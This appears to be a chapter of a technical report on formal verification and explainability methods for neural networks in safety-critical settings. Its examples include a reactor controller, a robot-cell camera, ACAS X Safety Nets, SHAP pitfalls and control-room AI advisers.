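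The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It answered only 125 of 200 questions about two image networks of a more complicated type, with about 70,000 parameters each. A supplier who says that a large network has been verified should therefore state the range of inputs that the verification covered. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) says that verification only works for networks of modest size, which is still broadly true when the range of inputs is wide enough to matter in use.

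Verifiers also make mistakes. One benchmark consisted of 50 questions with hidden counterexamples, so every claimed proof was wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, claimed 12 proofs on it, and CORA, which came fourth, claimed 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a rule on one machine but not on another. For the next edition, the organisers let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it broke the rule exactly in a fixed reference environment (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

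An assessor has good reason to ask for a second verifier, or for a proof that a simple separate program can check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. A second verifier may no longer take much work to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition, behind α,β-CROWN, which won again.

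### Checking every input

If the possible inputs form a finite list, engineers can run a neural network on all of them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft. ACAS X takes its advice from a precomputed table that scores every possible instruction in every listed situation. Even a much-reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer has about 512 MB. A neural network needs far less memory, but a wrong answer could send the aircraft towards the other one.

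A Safety Net combines the network with a list of its mistakes:

1. Developers train the network on the whole table. They keep no separate test data, because they want it to memorise the table rather than cope with new cases.
2. They run every listed input through the network and compare the answer with the table.
3. They store each input that the network gets wrong, together with the correct answer.
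4. In use, the system rounds the sensor readings to the nearest listed input and looks for it among the stored exceptions. It uses the network's answer only if the input is not there.

One version gives turning advice and the other gives climbing and descending advice. The numbers of errors below follow from the published percentages.

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
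| Inputs checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct answers from the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors stored as exceptions | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Storage for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Storage for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total storage | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The developers compared network designs and found that three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. The choice affects only the size of the system, since a worse network has more exceptions. Training took 77 hours for the first version and 269 for the second. An ordinary processor computes an answer in 20 to 46 microseconds, and ACAS X needs one answer per second.

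The two Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller than the 4 GiB table, but this overstates the savings because the table covers far more situations than the simplified versions, one of which fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Plain arrays with one byte of advice for each listed input would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the larger array to about 20 MiB. Compression may well save memory for the full ACAS X, where one part of the turning system could have 1.2 billion inputs, but they did not build a Safety Net of that size.

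The exhaustive check is more convincing than the saving because it establishes that the complete system agrees with the table at every listed input, which no sample could do. Between those inputs, the advice depends on the rounding. An earlier version by Damour and colleagues used verifiers to prove agreement over continuous regions, but only for a more restricted set of situations.

Exhaustive checking needs a finite set of inputs small enough to test in full. For the reactor's controller, five sensor readings with 50 levels each make 312.5 million combinations, which one processor could check in about four hours at 46 microseconds each. Ten such readings would take more than 140,000 years. A colour picture 52 pixels square has 256⁸¹¹² possible versions, far too many to check.

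Exhaustive checking also needs a known right answer for each input. For the reactor, engineers could fill the table using a slow calculation of the best coolant flow from the plant's equations, then have the network reproduce the results quickly. No such calculation exists for the camera. A program that could correctly determine whether any picture contained a person would already be the detector the designers want.

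### Stable, obedient or right

"Verified" can refer to three different claims about a network, and engineers can prove more of them for the reactor than for the robot cell.

| Claim | Reactor's controller | Robot cell's camera |
|---|---|---|
| The output is stable near tested inputs | Provable | Sometimes provable, for very small changes |
| The output obeys a written rule | Provable for rules about readings and coolant flow | Not provable for "detect every person", which nobody can write in terms of pixels |
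| The output is right about the world | Provable only if the plant's equations are right | Not provable |

The controller's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write a rule such as "if the temperature is more than five degrees above target, coolant flow is at least 60 per cent". If the network is small and has few inputs, a verifier has a good chance of either proving that the controller always follows the rule or finding a case where it doesn't. It is harder to verify that the controller keeps the reactor below its temperature limit, because that also depends on how the plant responds.

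*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this kind of problem. The tools start with a set of possible plant states, bound the controller's outputs, use the plant's equations to bound the states that follow, and repeat. In one example, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. The car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. A reactor batch lasts for hours, and step-by-step bounds would probably become too loose to be useful over that time.

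Engineers can avoid a time limit on the safety guarantee by proving that the plant never leaves a safe set of states once it is inside. VNN-COMP 2025 included twelve problems of this type, about control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved six and found counterexamples to the rest. A simple reactor model, with temperatures and concentrations as its state variables, could have a similar number.

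These proofs depend on the equations, and the controller's training may too. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), researchers checked a car controller against a rule that allowed for weak brakes. The training simulator had always assumed full braking power, and the check found situations where the controller relied on it. A reactor controller trained with a clean cooling jacket could similarly rely on full heat transfer when deposits have reduced it. Engineers can put a range of heat-transfer values into the equations and prove the rule for all of them. Within that range, the network then adds nothing to the rate of rule violations, but sensor faults, hardware failures and conditions outside the range can still cause them.

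For the camera, only the first claim can feasibly be proved, and it is weak. On a small object detector, α,β-CROWN proved for 61 of 72 pictures that slight changes to the pixels would not make the network stop detecting the object. In the indoor-camera benchmark, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Stability also doesn't mean the network is right, because a network can be perfectly stable while missing a kneeling worker in one picture and in every slightly altered copy.

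The obstacle to the second claim is writing the specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network should handle, so most specifications cover small regions around the training examples. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states in words the safety rule that the controller always predicts a right turn "if the input image indicates a *RIGHT* turn". A verifier cannot use this rule until someone defines which pixel values indicate a right turn. Defining "a person is present" poses the same problem, with more variety in posture, clothing and lighting, and faster verifiers will not solve it.

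A partial solution is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. The taxiing benchmark does this with a second network that generates a runway picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. A rule about steering is easy to write with only four inputs, which helps to explain the 59 proofs. For the robot cell, a generator could draw a worker from a position, a posture and a lighting level. The proof would cover every picture the generator can draw, but a real visitor in a dark coat might not resemble any of them.

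Engineers can also assume that a learned component meets its requirements and prove that the system is safe under that assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* describes contracts, which state what a learned component must deliver for the whole system to be safe. A contract for the camera might require a detection within five frames of a person crossing the boundary. The designers could then prove that the arm stops in time whenever the network meets the contract. The proof does not show how safe the cell is when the network breaks the contract, and statistical testing is still needed to estimate how often that happens.

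## Explaining the model to engineers and safety assessors

Nobody can yet write "detect every person" as a rule that a verifier could check, and testing a single robot cell to show that it misses at most one person in ten million entries would take centuries. Assessors therefore also ask why a network makes the decisions it does, and the right method for explaining them depends on the question.

| Question | Suitable method | Example |
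|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drive the output? | A readable model, or feature attribution such as SHAP | How much of the coolant flow is due to the temperature |
| Does the model rely on an accidental cue? | Saliency maps to suggest the cue, then altered pictures to test it | The same worker with and without an orange vest |
| Where will it stop working? | Analysis of the network's internals, and monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs | Whether any part of the network responds to kneeling people |
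| What happened in an incident? | Counterfactuals, run on the recorded inputs | The smallest change to the picture that restores the detection |

A readable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or an additive model, needs no separate explanation. An additive model gives each input its own curve and sums the results. If the reactor's controller were additive, an engineer could plot the temperature curve and see whether the coolant flow ever falls as the vessel gets hotter.

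The other methods are post-hoc, meaning engineers apply them to a finished model. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output, and a saliency map does the same for a picture by colouring the pixels that mattered. A counterfactual is a changed input that would have led to a different output. In internal analysis, engineers look for neurons, or groups of neurons, that respond to a recognisable concept.

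*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts on explanation methods and certification. Many of them used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they doubted its reliability.

### Dividing one output between two inputs

Suppose a model sets the coolant flow y, as a percentage of the maximum, from two inputs. T is the number of degrees above the target temperature, and R is the rise in degrees per minute:

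y = 40 + 4T + 10R + 2TR

When T is 5 and R is 1, the flow is 80 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a baseline reactor that is steady and on target. Shapley values, which SHAP computes or estimates, divide the extra 40 percentage points between T and R. Each input's Shapley value is the average change in flow it causes when the inputs are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones, in every possible order.

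| Order | Change due to temperature | Change due to rate of rise |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Rate first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The shares add up to 40, as they must. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so SHAP software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

The result depends on the baseline. If the engineers choose a reactor that is already five degrees too hot but steady, the baseline flow is 60 per cent. The rate of rise then receives all 20 points of the difference and the temperature receives none, although one more degree would raise the flow by six points. SHAP normally averages over many baseline readings from the training data, so its shares depend on which batches the plant recorded.

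### Two thermometers that always agree

Suppose instead that the vessel has two thermometers, A and B, which agreed in every training batch. Three models would fit those data equally well, and all of them give a flow of 80 per cent when both thermometers read five degrees above target. They give different flows if A sticks at zero while the vessel is five degrees too hot.

| Model | Share for A | Share for B | Flow if A sticks at zero |
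|---|---|---|---|
| y = 40 + 8A | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| y = 40 + 8B | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| y = 40 + 4A + 4B | 20 | 20 | 60% |

These shares are a useful warning that the top model depends entirely on one thermometer. But to calculate them, SHAP has to run the models on combinations of readings that never occurred, such as A at 5 and B at 0. A variant called conditional SHAP avoids this by giving each missing input the value that normally accompanies the known one. Since the thermometers always agreed, either reading implies the other, so conditional SHAP gives A and B 20 points each in all three models. An assessor who saw this even split for the top model might conclude that B would compensate for a fault in A, when in fact the flow would stay at 40 per cent while the reactor heated up.

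The random starting number used in training may alone determine which of several equally good models results. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no importance ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties). If two equally good models rank inputs A and B in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must change when retraining replaces one model with the other. For interchangeable inputs, the order flips in up to half of all retrainings. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings.

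Caraker and colleagues also describe a check that needs only five retrained models. For each model, engineers subtract one input's importance from another's. They then divide the average difference by its standard error, and if the ratio is below 1.96, they should treat the inputs as tied. For example, if A's importance minus B's is 30, −20, 25, −35 and 10 points in the five models, the average is 2, the standard error is about 13 and the ratio is 0.16.

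Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which brings the flip rate below 1 per cent and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. This suits an engineer who wants to know which measurements matter in the process, but it is wrong for an assessor, who has to judge one frozen model. Averaging over models that use A and models that use B splits the importance evenly between the two, which again hides the installed model's dependence on a single thermometer.

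### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

Some saliency methods mostly trace the edges in a picture and would produce a similar map for almost any network. A bright patch over a worker's head and arms in a map from the robot cell may therefore be weak evidence that the network has found the person. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this fault. Engineers replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redraw the map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend on anything the network learned. Another test compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

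Saliency methods differ widely on these tests. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank picture to the real one. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), randomizing just the last layer brought the rank correlation between the method's original and new maps close to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, did much worse in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after the experimenters scrambled several blocks of layers.

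The choice of pictures also affects whether a saliency method passes these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put more than one object in each picture and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, so that each map had a known object to highlight. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, passed on this task. A method's failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be partly due to the photographs.

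*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, so the makers of the cell's camera could use them too. A pass would show only that the map depends on the trained weights, not that the map is right or that the network uses the highlighted area sensibly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example in which maps of the evidence for a Siberian husky and for a transverse flute highlight essentially the same parts of one photograph. An assessor who sees only the map for "person" should therefore also ask for the map for "no person".

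### Where attribution does no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined methods whose shares add up to the difference from the baseline and which treat an input that acts separately from the others as if it were alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The researchers asked whether an engineer could use the shares to tell how the model behaves near a given reading, for instance whether a higher temperature would raise or lower the flow. For any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, they proved that:

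specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and by the theorem, no rule based on the shares can guarantee a better combination. The shares depend partly on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the reading. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways near the reading and still receive identical shares, if their behaviour far away differs by just enough to compensate.

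A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and picked 20 test examples. They measured each network's true behaviour by varying one input in 20 small steps and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods, such as using the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

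As an alternative, they recommend the method they used to find the true behaviour. An engineer who wants to know how the reactor's controller responds to temperature can hold the other inputs constant, vary the temperature and plot the flow. This takes a fraction of a second, and a verifier can often extend the result to a whole range of readings.

Explanation methods also disagree with one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. Two conflicting explanations can both be correct. In the coolant formula, when T is 5 and R is 1, one more degree adds six points to the flow, and an extra degree per minute adds 20. The gradient therefore ranks the rate of rise above the temperature, although the Shapley values were 15 for the rate of rise and 25 for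 the temperature. The rankings differ because the gradient measures the effect of the next small change, while the Shapley values divide the whole difference from the baseline between the two inputs.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more closely. This would make reports more consistent, but it would also remove a useful check, because the methods no longer provide independent evidence once a model has been trained to make them agree.

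### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes work instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, users cannot tell whether the case in front of them is in the other 10 per cent.

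A copy can match the original model's outputs while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The formula depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Conditional SHAP produced the same kind of error when it gave half the credit to thermometer B, which the model did not use.

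Rudin rejects the common view that readable models are less accurate when the data has meaningful columns, such as temperatures or ages. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped the team correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. A three-rule model that used only age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information.

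This evidence is good for the problems it covers, but reoffending and cable failures are hard for anyone to predict, so simple and complex models may both soon reach the limit of what can be predicted from the data. Recognising a person in a picture is different, because people do it almost perfectly while simple rules about pixels do it badly. A difference of 1 per cent also matters more in a safety function. If a readable model missed one more entry in every hundred than the network did, that difference alone would be 100,000 times the robot cell's limit.

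The opposite view in TR 5469 is that more explainable models sometimes make poorer decisions, because an explanation of reasonable size can contain only limited information. TR 5469 gives no measurements to support this, but it does mention tools that reduce large decision trees, or collections of them, to something a person can review.

For the reactor, Rudin's argument is stronger. The controller has a few inputs with physical meanings, and engineers can build in a constraint, such as never reducing the flow when the temperature rises. A supplier who offers a neural network instead should show that they seriously tried to build a readable model and that it performed worse. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build one.

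Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but she expects that designers can build some of it in. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed so that engineers can trace its output to individual image patches. The maps of these patches changed greatly when the researchers scrambled the classifier's weights, as they should. In the robot cell, such a network would show which patches led it to detect a person, but not what in those patches resembled one.

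### What the standards and SAFEXPLAIN expect of explanations

TR 5469 says in clause 9.6 that it is currently impractical to require a sufficient explanation from every Class II system, meaning one that needs methods beyond the existing standards. It recommends partial techniques, which it calls grey-box, such as heat maps of the internal nodes that contributed to a decision. These are most useful when a network does not behave as its developers intended.

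According to the same clause, understanding the middle layers of a network does not justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate that claim. For example, engineers might find a group of neurons in the camera network that responds whenever a kneeling person is in view, but a later layer may cancel that signal when the floor is bright, and the arm would keep moving. To rule this out, the engineers would have to trace the signal to the output under every kind of lighting.

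The clause also allows engineers to study a trained model, extract what it has learned and write that knowledge as conventional software. This option fits the reactor well. If the network adds coolant whenever the temperature has risen for three minutes, engineers can program that rule directly and have it assessed under IEC 61508. They lose whatever else the network had learned, but no longer have to explain the network.

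Where a full explanation is not possible, clause 8.3 still calls for a methodical, documented evaluation of the model's interpretability that takes the risk into account. This evaluation helps developers choose between models and helps investigators analyse failures. After a missed entry, for example, investigators could replay the recorded frames through the same version of the network, then brighten the picture or remove a reflection until the network detected the entry.

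SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project coordinated by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center from 2022 to 2025, tried to reconcile deep learning with functional safety in cars, trains and spacecraft. Its published results are more about confidence in a model's predictions than about the reasons for them. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's report on its first 18 months, describes methods for assessing whether a prediction deserves trust. They can detect an input unlike the training data, such as a dog shown to a network trained only on people. They can also detect a familiar-looking input that the model handles unreliably, and a picture with too little information, as when two objects overlap.

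CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists 13 publications from the project. Only the general overview has "explainable" in its title, and most of the others deal with redundancy, uncertainty, attacks or execution time. The partners produced *AI-FSM* (2024), an annex that adds steps for AI to conventional functional safety management. According to the report on the first period, relevant organisations assessed the project's safety lifecycle positively.

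The space company AIKO led a case study in which a spacecraft approaches another satellite and a network estimates the target's position and orientation from camera images. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports on a live demonstration with noisy sensors, delayed frames and deliberate disturbances to the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly that the team injected, while a separate safety module kept assessing whether docking was feasible. An alarm about a late frame does not explain why an estimate is wrong, although AIKO presents the demonstration as explainable AI. Detecting every anomaly the team chose also does not establish a failure rate. Even if the diagnostics detected all of 20 randomly selected anomalies, that would show only that they miss fewer than about one in seven.

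The monitors help identify where a model will stop working. Attribution is poorly suited to this because a saliency map of a familiar image contains no information about how the model will handle an unfamiliar one.

### Whether an explanation can stand in for a failure rate

For a large network, no post-hoc explanation can replace a failure rate. Engineers might approximate the camera network with a readable model and use their analysis of that model as evidence about the original. They would then have to show that the two disagree on fewer than one entry in ten million, which takes 30 million representative entries without a disagreement. The comparison needs no human reviewers, but it needs as many entries as testing the network directly.

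A model simple enough for engineers to understand by reading it needs no separate explanation. If the reactor's controller is a short formula, for example, they can assess it as Class I software, though they still need failure rates for the thermometers, the computer and the valve.

An explanation can help engineers decide what to test when they estimate a failure rate, although the estimate itself comes entirely from the trials. Suppose a saliency map suggests that the camera network responds to orange vests, and one entry in 10,000 is made by a visitor without one. A random sample of 3,000 entries would probably include no such visitor. If the engineers instead stage 3,000 entries without vests and the system misses none, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these visitors. Visitors without vests then add at most 10⁻⁷ to the overall miss rate,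 but that is the cell's entire limit, so the engineers would need to run more trials or issue vests to visitors.

In principle, an explanation could also shorten the test by raising the engineers' confidence beforehand. By the Bayesian formula used earlier for the camera, it would have to make them more than 50% confident that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁹. Engineers cannot use a saliency map to distinguish a network with that miss rate from one with a miss rate 10,000 times higher.

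The experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much explanations add to certification. Some expected little, because performance thresholds are already enough or because explanation methods are not robust enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, saw them as one small piece of evidence beside testing and formal verification. Neither group expected explanations to assure safety. The researchers found these experts through their own contacts, so the interviews do not show how common each view is. *AI Certification*, by three of the same researchers (Fresz, Brajovic and Huber), concludes that explanation methods cannot fully establish whether a model is safe to use, and that certification will rest mainly on examining how developers built it.

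Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, ask for a precise definition of the application, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and a test on random samples that had no influence on the training. They consider other inspection methods important but secondary. The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), where Doms works, has made functional trustworthiness one of three pillars of its framework for auditing AI. Nessler and colleagues are right to put testing first, but this does not help where the required sample is unobtainable, as it is for the robot cell. An explanation is no stronger as evidence when testing is impossible, so the designers then have to restrict the AI or add another protection.

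Explanations are most valuable for finding faults. The interviewed experts reported successes in detecting errors and biases, checking whether a model was plausible and understanding the data. According to Fresz and colleagues, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 recommends this kind of analysis to show that decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts, and developers can make it a pass-or-fail criterion. A safety case can also be made without explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians and whose learned models do not explain their outputs.

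### Checking an explanation before it enters a safety case

Two of the interviewed experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but have no process for checking whether it is correct. With explanations, a manufacturer can submit false evidence in good faith. The tests described above can be combined into a procedure that engineers complete before they put an explanation into a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe:

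1. Write down the question and the safety claim that depends on the answer before running any explanation method. "Does the colour of a vest affect detection?" is specific enough to test, unlike "Does the network understand people?"
2. Record the model version, the method, its settings and the baseline. Repeat the calculation with a different random start and another reasonable baseline, and reject any conclusion that changes.
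3. Scramble the model's weights. If the explanation hardly changes, discard the method for this model.
4. Train a copy of the model on data with a planted cue, such as a sticker that appears only when a person is present. Confirm that the copy relies on the sticker, then check that the method finds it.
5. Change the supposed cause directly and measure the output. Give the same worker different vests, or hold one thermometer at zero while the other rises.
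6. Choose the cases at random, include some that the model got wrong, and report every case in which the explanation and the direct change disagreed.
7. Repeat the procedure after each retraining, since the new model may depend on different inputs even if its accuracy is the same.

The direct change in step 5 is the most important check, and its result can often replace the explanation in the safety case. Suppose engineers photograph 300 randomly chosen entries twice, with and without an orange vest, and the network's decision never differs. They can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the vest changes the decision in fewer than 1 per cent of such entries. This would not establish that the network recognises people by their shape, even if every saliency map highlighted the head and arms.

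## Explaining the model's output to plant operators

An assessor can spend weeks altering inputs and retraining models to check an explanation, but an operator in the reactor's control room has seconds or minutes to decide whether to follow, question or overrule the AI's advice. In the robot cell, nobody can review the camera's decision in time, because the arm has to stop within a fraction of a second. Human review requires a slower process, such as the reactor's. Suppose that the reactor's learned model now recommends a coolant flow and an operator sets the valve.

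### What a display can show

| Information | Example for the reactor | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | Raise the coolant flow to 80 per cent | A few seconds to read, but nothing to check it against |
| Reasons | The vessel is 5 degrees too hot and still warming | Time to compare the reasons with the instruments |
| Confidence | 70 per cent sure that the cooling jacket is blocked | Quick to read, but hard to act on |
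| Limits of validity | The training data include no batches with a broken agitator | Little during an upset if the operator learned them beforehand |
| Predicted consequences | Without action, the vessel reaches its trip limit in six minutes | Time to compare the options |

A confidence figure is useful only if diagnoses given 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. The operator can check a prediction by watching whether it comes true, although by then there may be less time to act.

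Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built an advisory system, described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, that could also display how close each alarm is, when an event may happen and how likely it is. They warn designers to select from this information carefully, because too much of it would overwhelm the operator.

### The simulated formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested their system on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator has 80 alarms, and some irrelevant ones go off as a distraction. The AI combines two models. The first, a probability model built largely from the plant's physical equations, detects conflicts such as a low nitrogen flow even though the automatic control is on. It infers the likely fault and recommends a range for the new setting, for instance 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. The second,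 a learned model, picks an exact value, such as 5.6. The system discards this value if it falls outside the range.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes the same kind of display, a panel that showed a shortened procedure and the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. Participants who agreed with the advice had to acknowledge it before following it.

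The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them master's students in chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had the AI. They faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the backup took two minutes to start. In the third, cooling failed in the heat recovery section, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator made the repair. The table gives average times in seconds for the 21 people in each group whose performance the researchers analysed.

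| Fault | Switch to manual control, without AI | Switch to manual control, with AI | Corrective action, without AI | Corrective action, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Heat recovery cooling | 190 | 117 | not comparable | not comparable |

The AI clearly sped up the switch to manual control for the first two faults and the corrective action for the second. The other differences could be due to chance. In the last two cells, a longer time is better because, for the cooling fault, the researchers recorded how long participants kept the temperature under control. The group with the AI averaged 680 seconds, slightly worse than the 788 seconds for the group without it, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

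That definition comes from *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a larger study on the same simulator. Its 92 participants were split into four groups. The first had basic equipment, the second also had prioritised alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of these plus the AI. Two of these groups appear to be the ones in the earlier paper, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

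The AI did not significantly reduce the error rate for any of the three faults, though it did lead to more accurate settings and milder consequences for the nitrogen fault. The only significant drop in errors came from prioritising the alarms, and only for the cooling fault, which set off a flood of them. This result is uncertain because Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between the groups with and without prioritised alarms, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The group with prioritised alarms also set the cooling less accurately. Still, plant managers considering an AI adviser have some reason to improve their alarms first.

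Participants with the AI knew less about what was happening. When Mietkiewicz and colleagues interrupted participants to ask about the state of the plant, the group with the AI scored lower on monitoring and intervention than the group without it. The two groups rated their own awareness about equally on a questionnaire afterwards, which suggests that the people who relied on the AI did not notice what they had missed. The paper's abstract reports a lower mental workload with the AI, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly, and only frustration was clearly lower.

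These experiments are reasonable evidence that good advice saves time on simple faults. None of them gave participants deliberately wrong advice, so they don't show whether an operator would notice bad advice. The lower awareness is a bad sign, because an operator who has stopped following the plant has little to compare the advice with.

### Nuclear control rooms

Researchers in the nuclear industry have studied professional crews, but mostly with automation that acts by itself rather than AI that advises. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in full nuclear simulators. In two, crews performed better when displays showed what local automatic devices, such as interlocks and controllers, were doing. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own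 display, and the benefit did not appear. An AI that recommends a sequence of actions resembles the third case more than the first two.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of the most prominent design model for displays that explain automation to operators. Under this model, which comes from American military research, displays should show the automation's goals, its reasons and the outcomes it predicts. Showing more information only sometimes improved performance. Effects on workload were weak or limited to some kinds of load, and effects on awareness were small or absent. The reviewers thought it was too early to accept the model as validated.

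Hiding the automation can be worse. Skraaning and colleagues discuss MCAS, the automatic function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Its developers designed it to work unseen by pilots. That approach is safe only if people never need to correct the automation.

Control rooms are also full of interruptions. Pan, Yang and colleagues had people diagnose faults on a nuclear simulation platform and interrupted them with spoken messages, alarms to confirm or questions about readings. For all three kinds, complex interruptions led to fewer correct diagnoses, longer diagnosis times and a higher workload than simple ones. An explanation that an operator can check in a quiet room may therefore be of no use during an upset.

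### When explanations expose wrong advice and when they hide it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In experiments where the machine gave wrong advice, explanations reduced this bias in some studies and increased it in others, although people often expect them to reduce it.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result. In the study, 48 workers at a Siemens factory had about ten seconds to check each of 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Every worker saw the AI's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Workers with heatmaps were no slower, and they overruled 96.9 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 per cent for those who had only the score.

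The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Here the heatmaps did not help them catch the model's errors. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8 per cent of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without. The heatmaps still improved overall accuracy because radiologists who had them accepted more of the correct predictions.

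The difference probably arose because the factory workers could check the explanation. They had a picture of a faultless board beside the one under inspection, so they could see at once whether a component was missing at the marked spot. A bright patch on an X-ray only shows a radiologist where to look and does not make the judgement easier.

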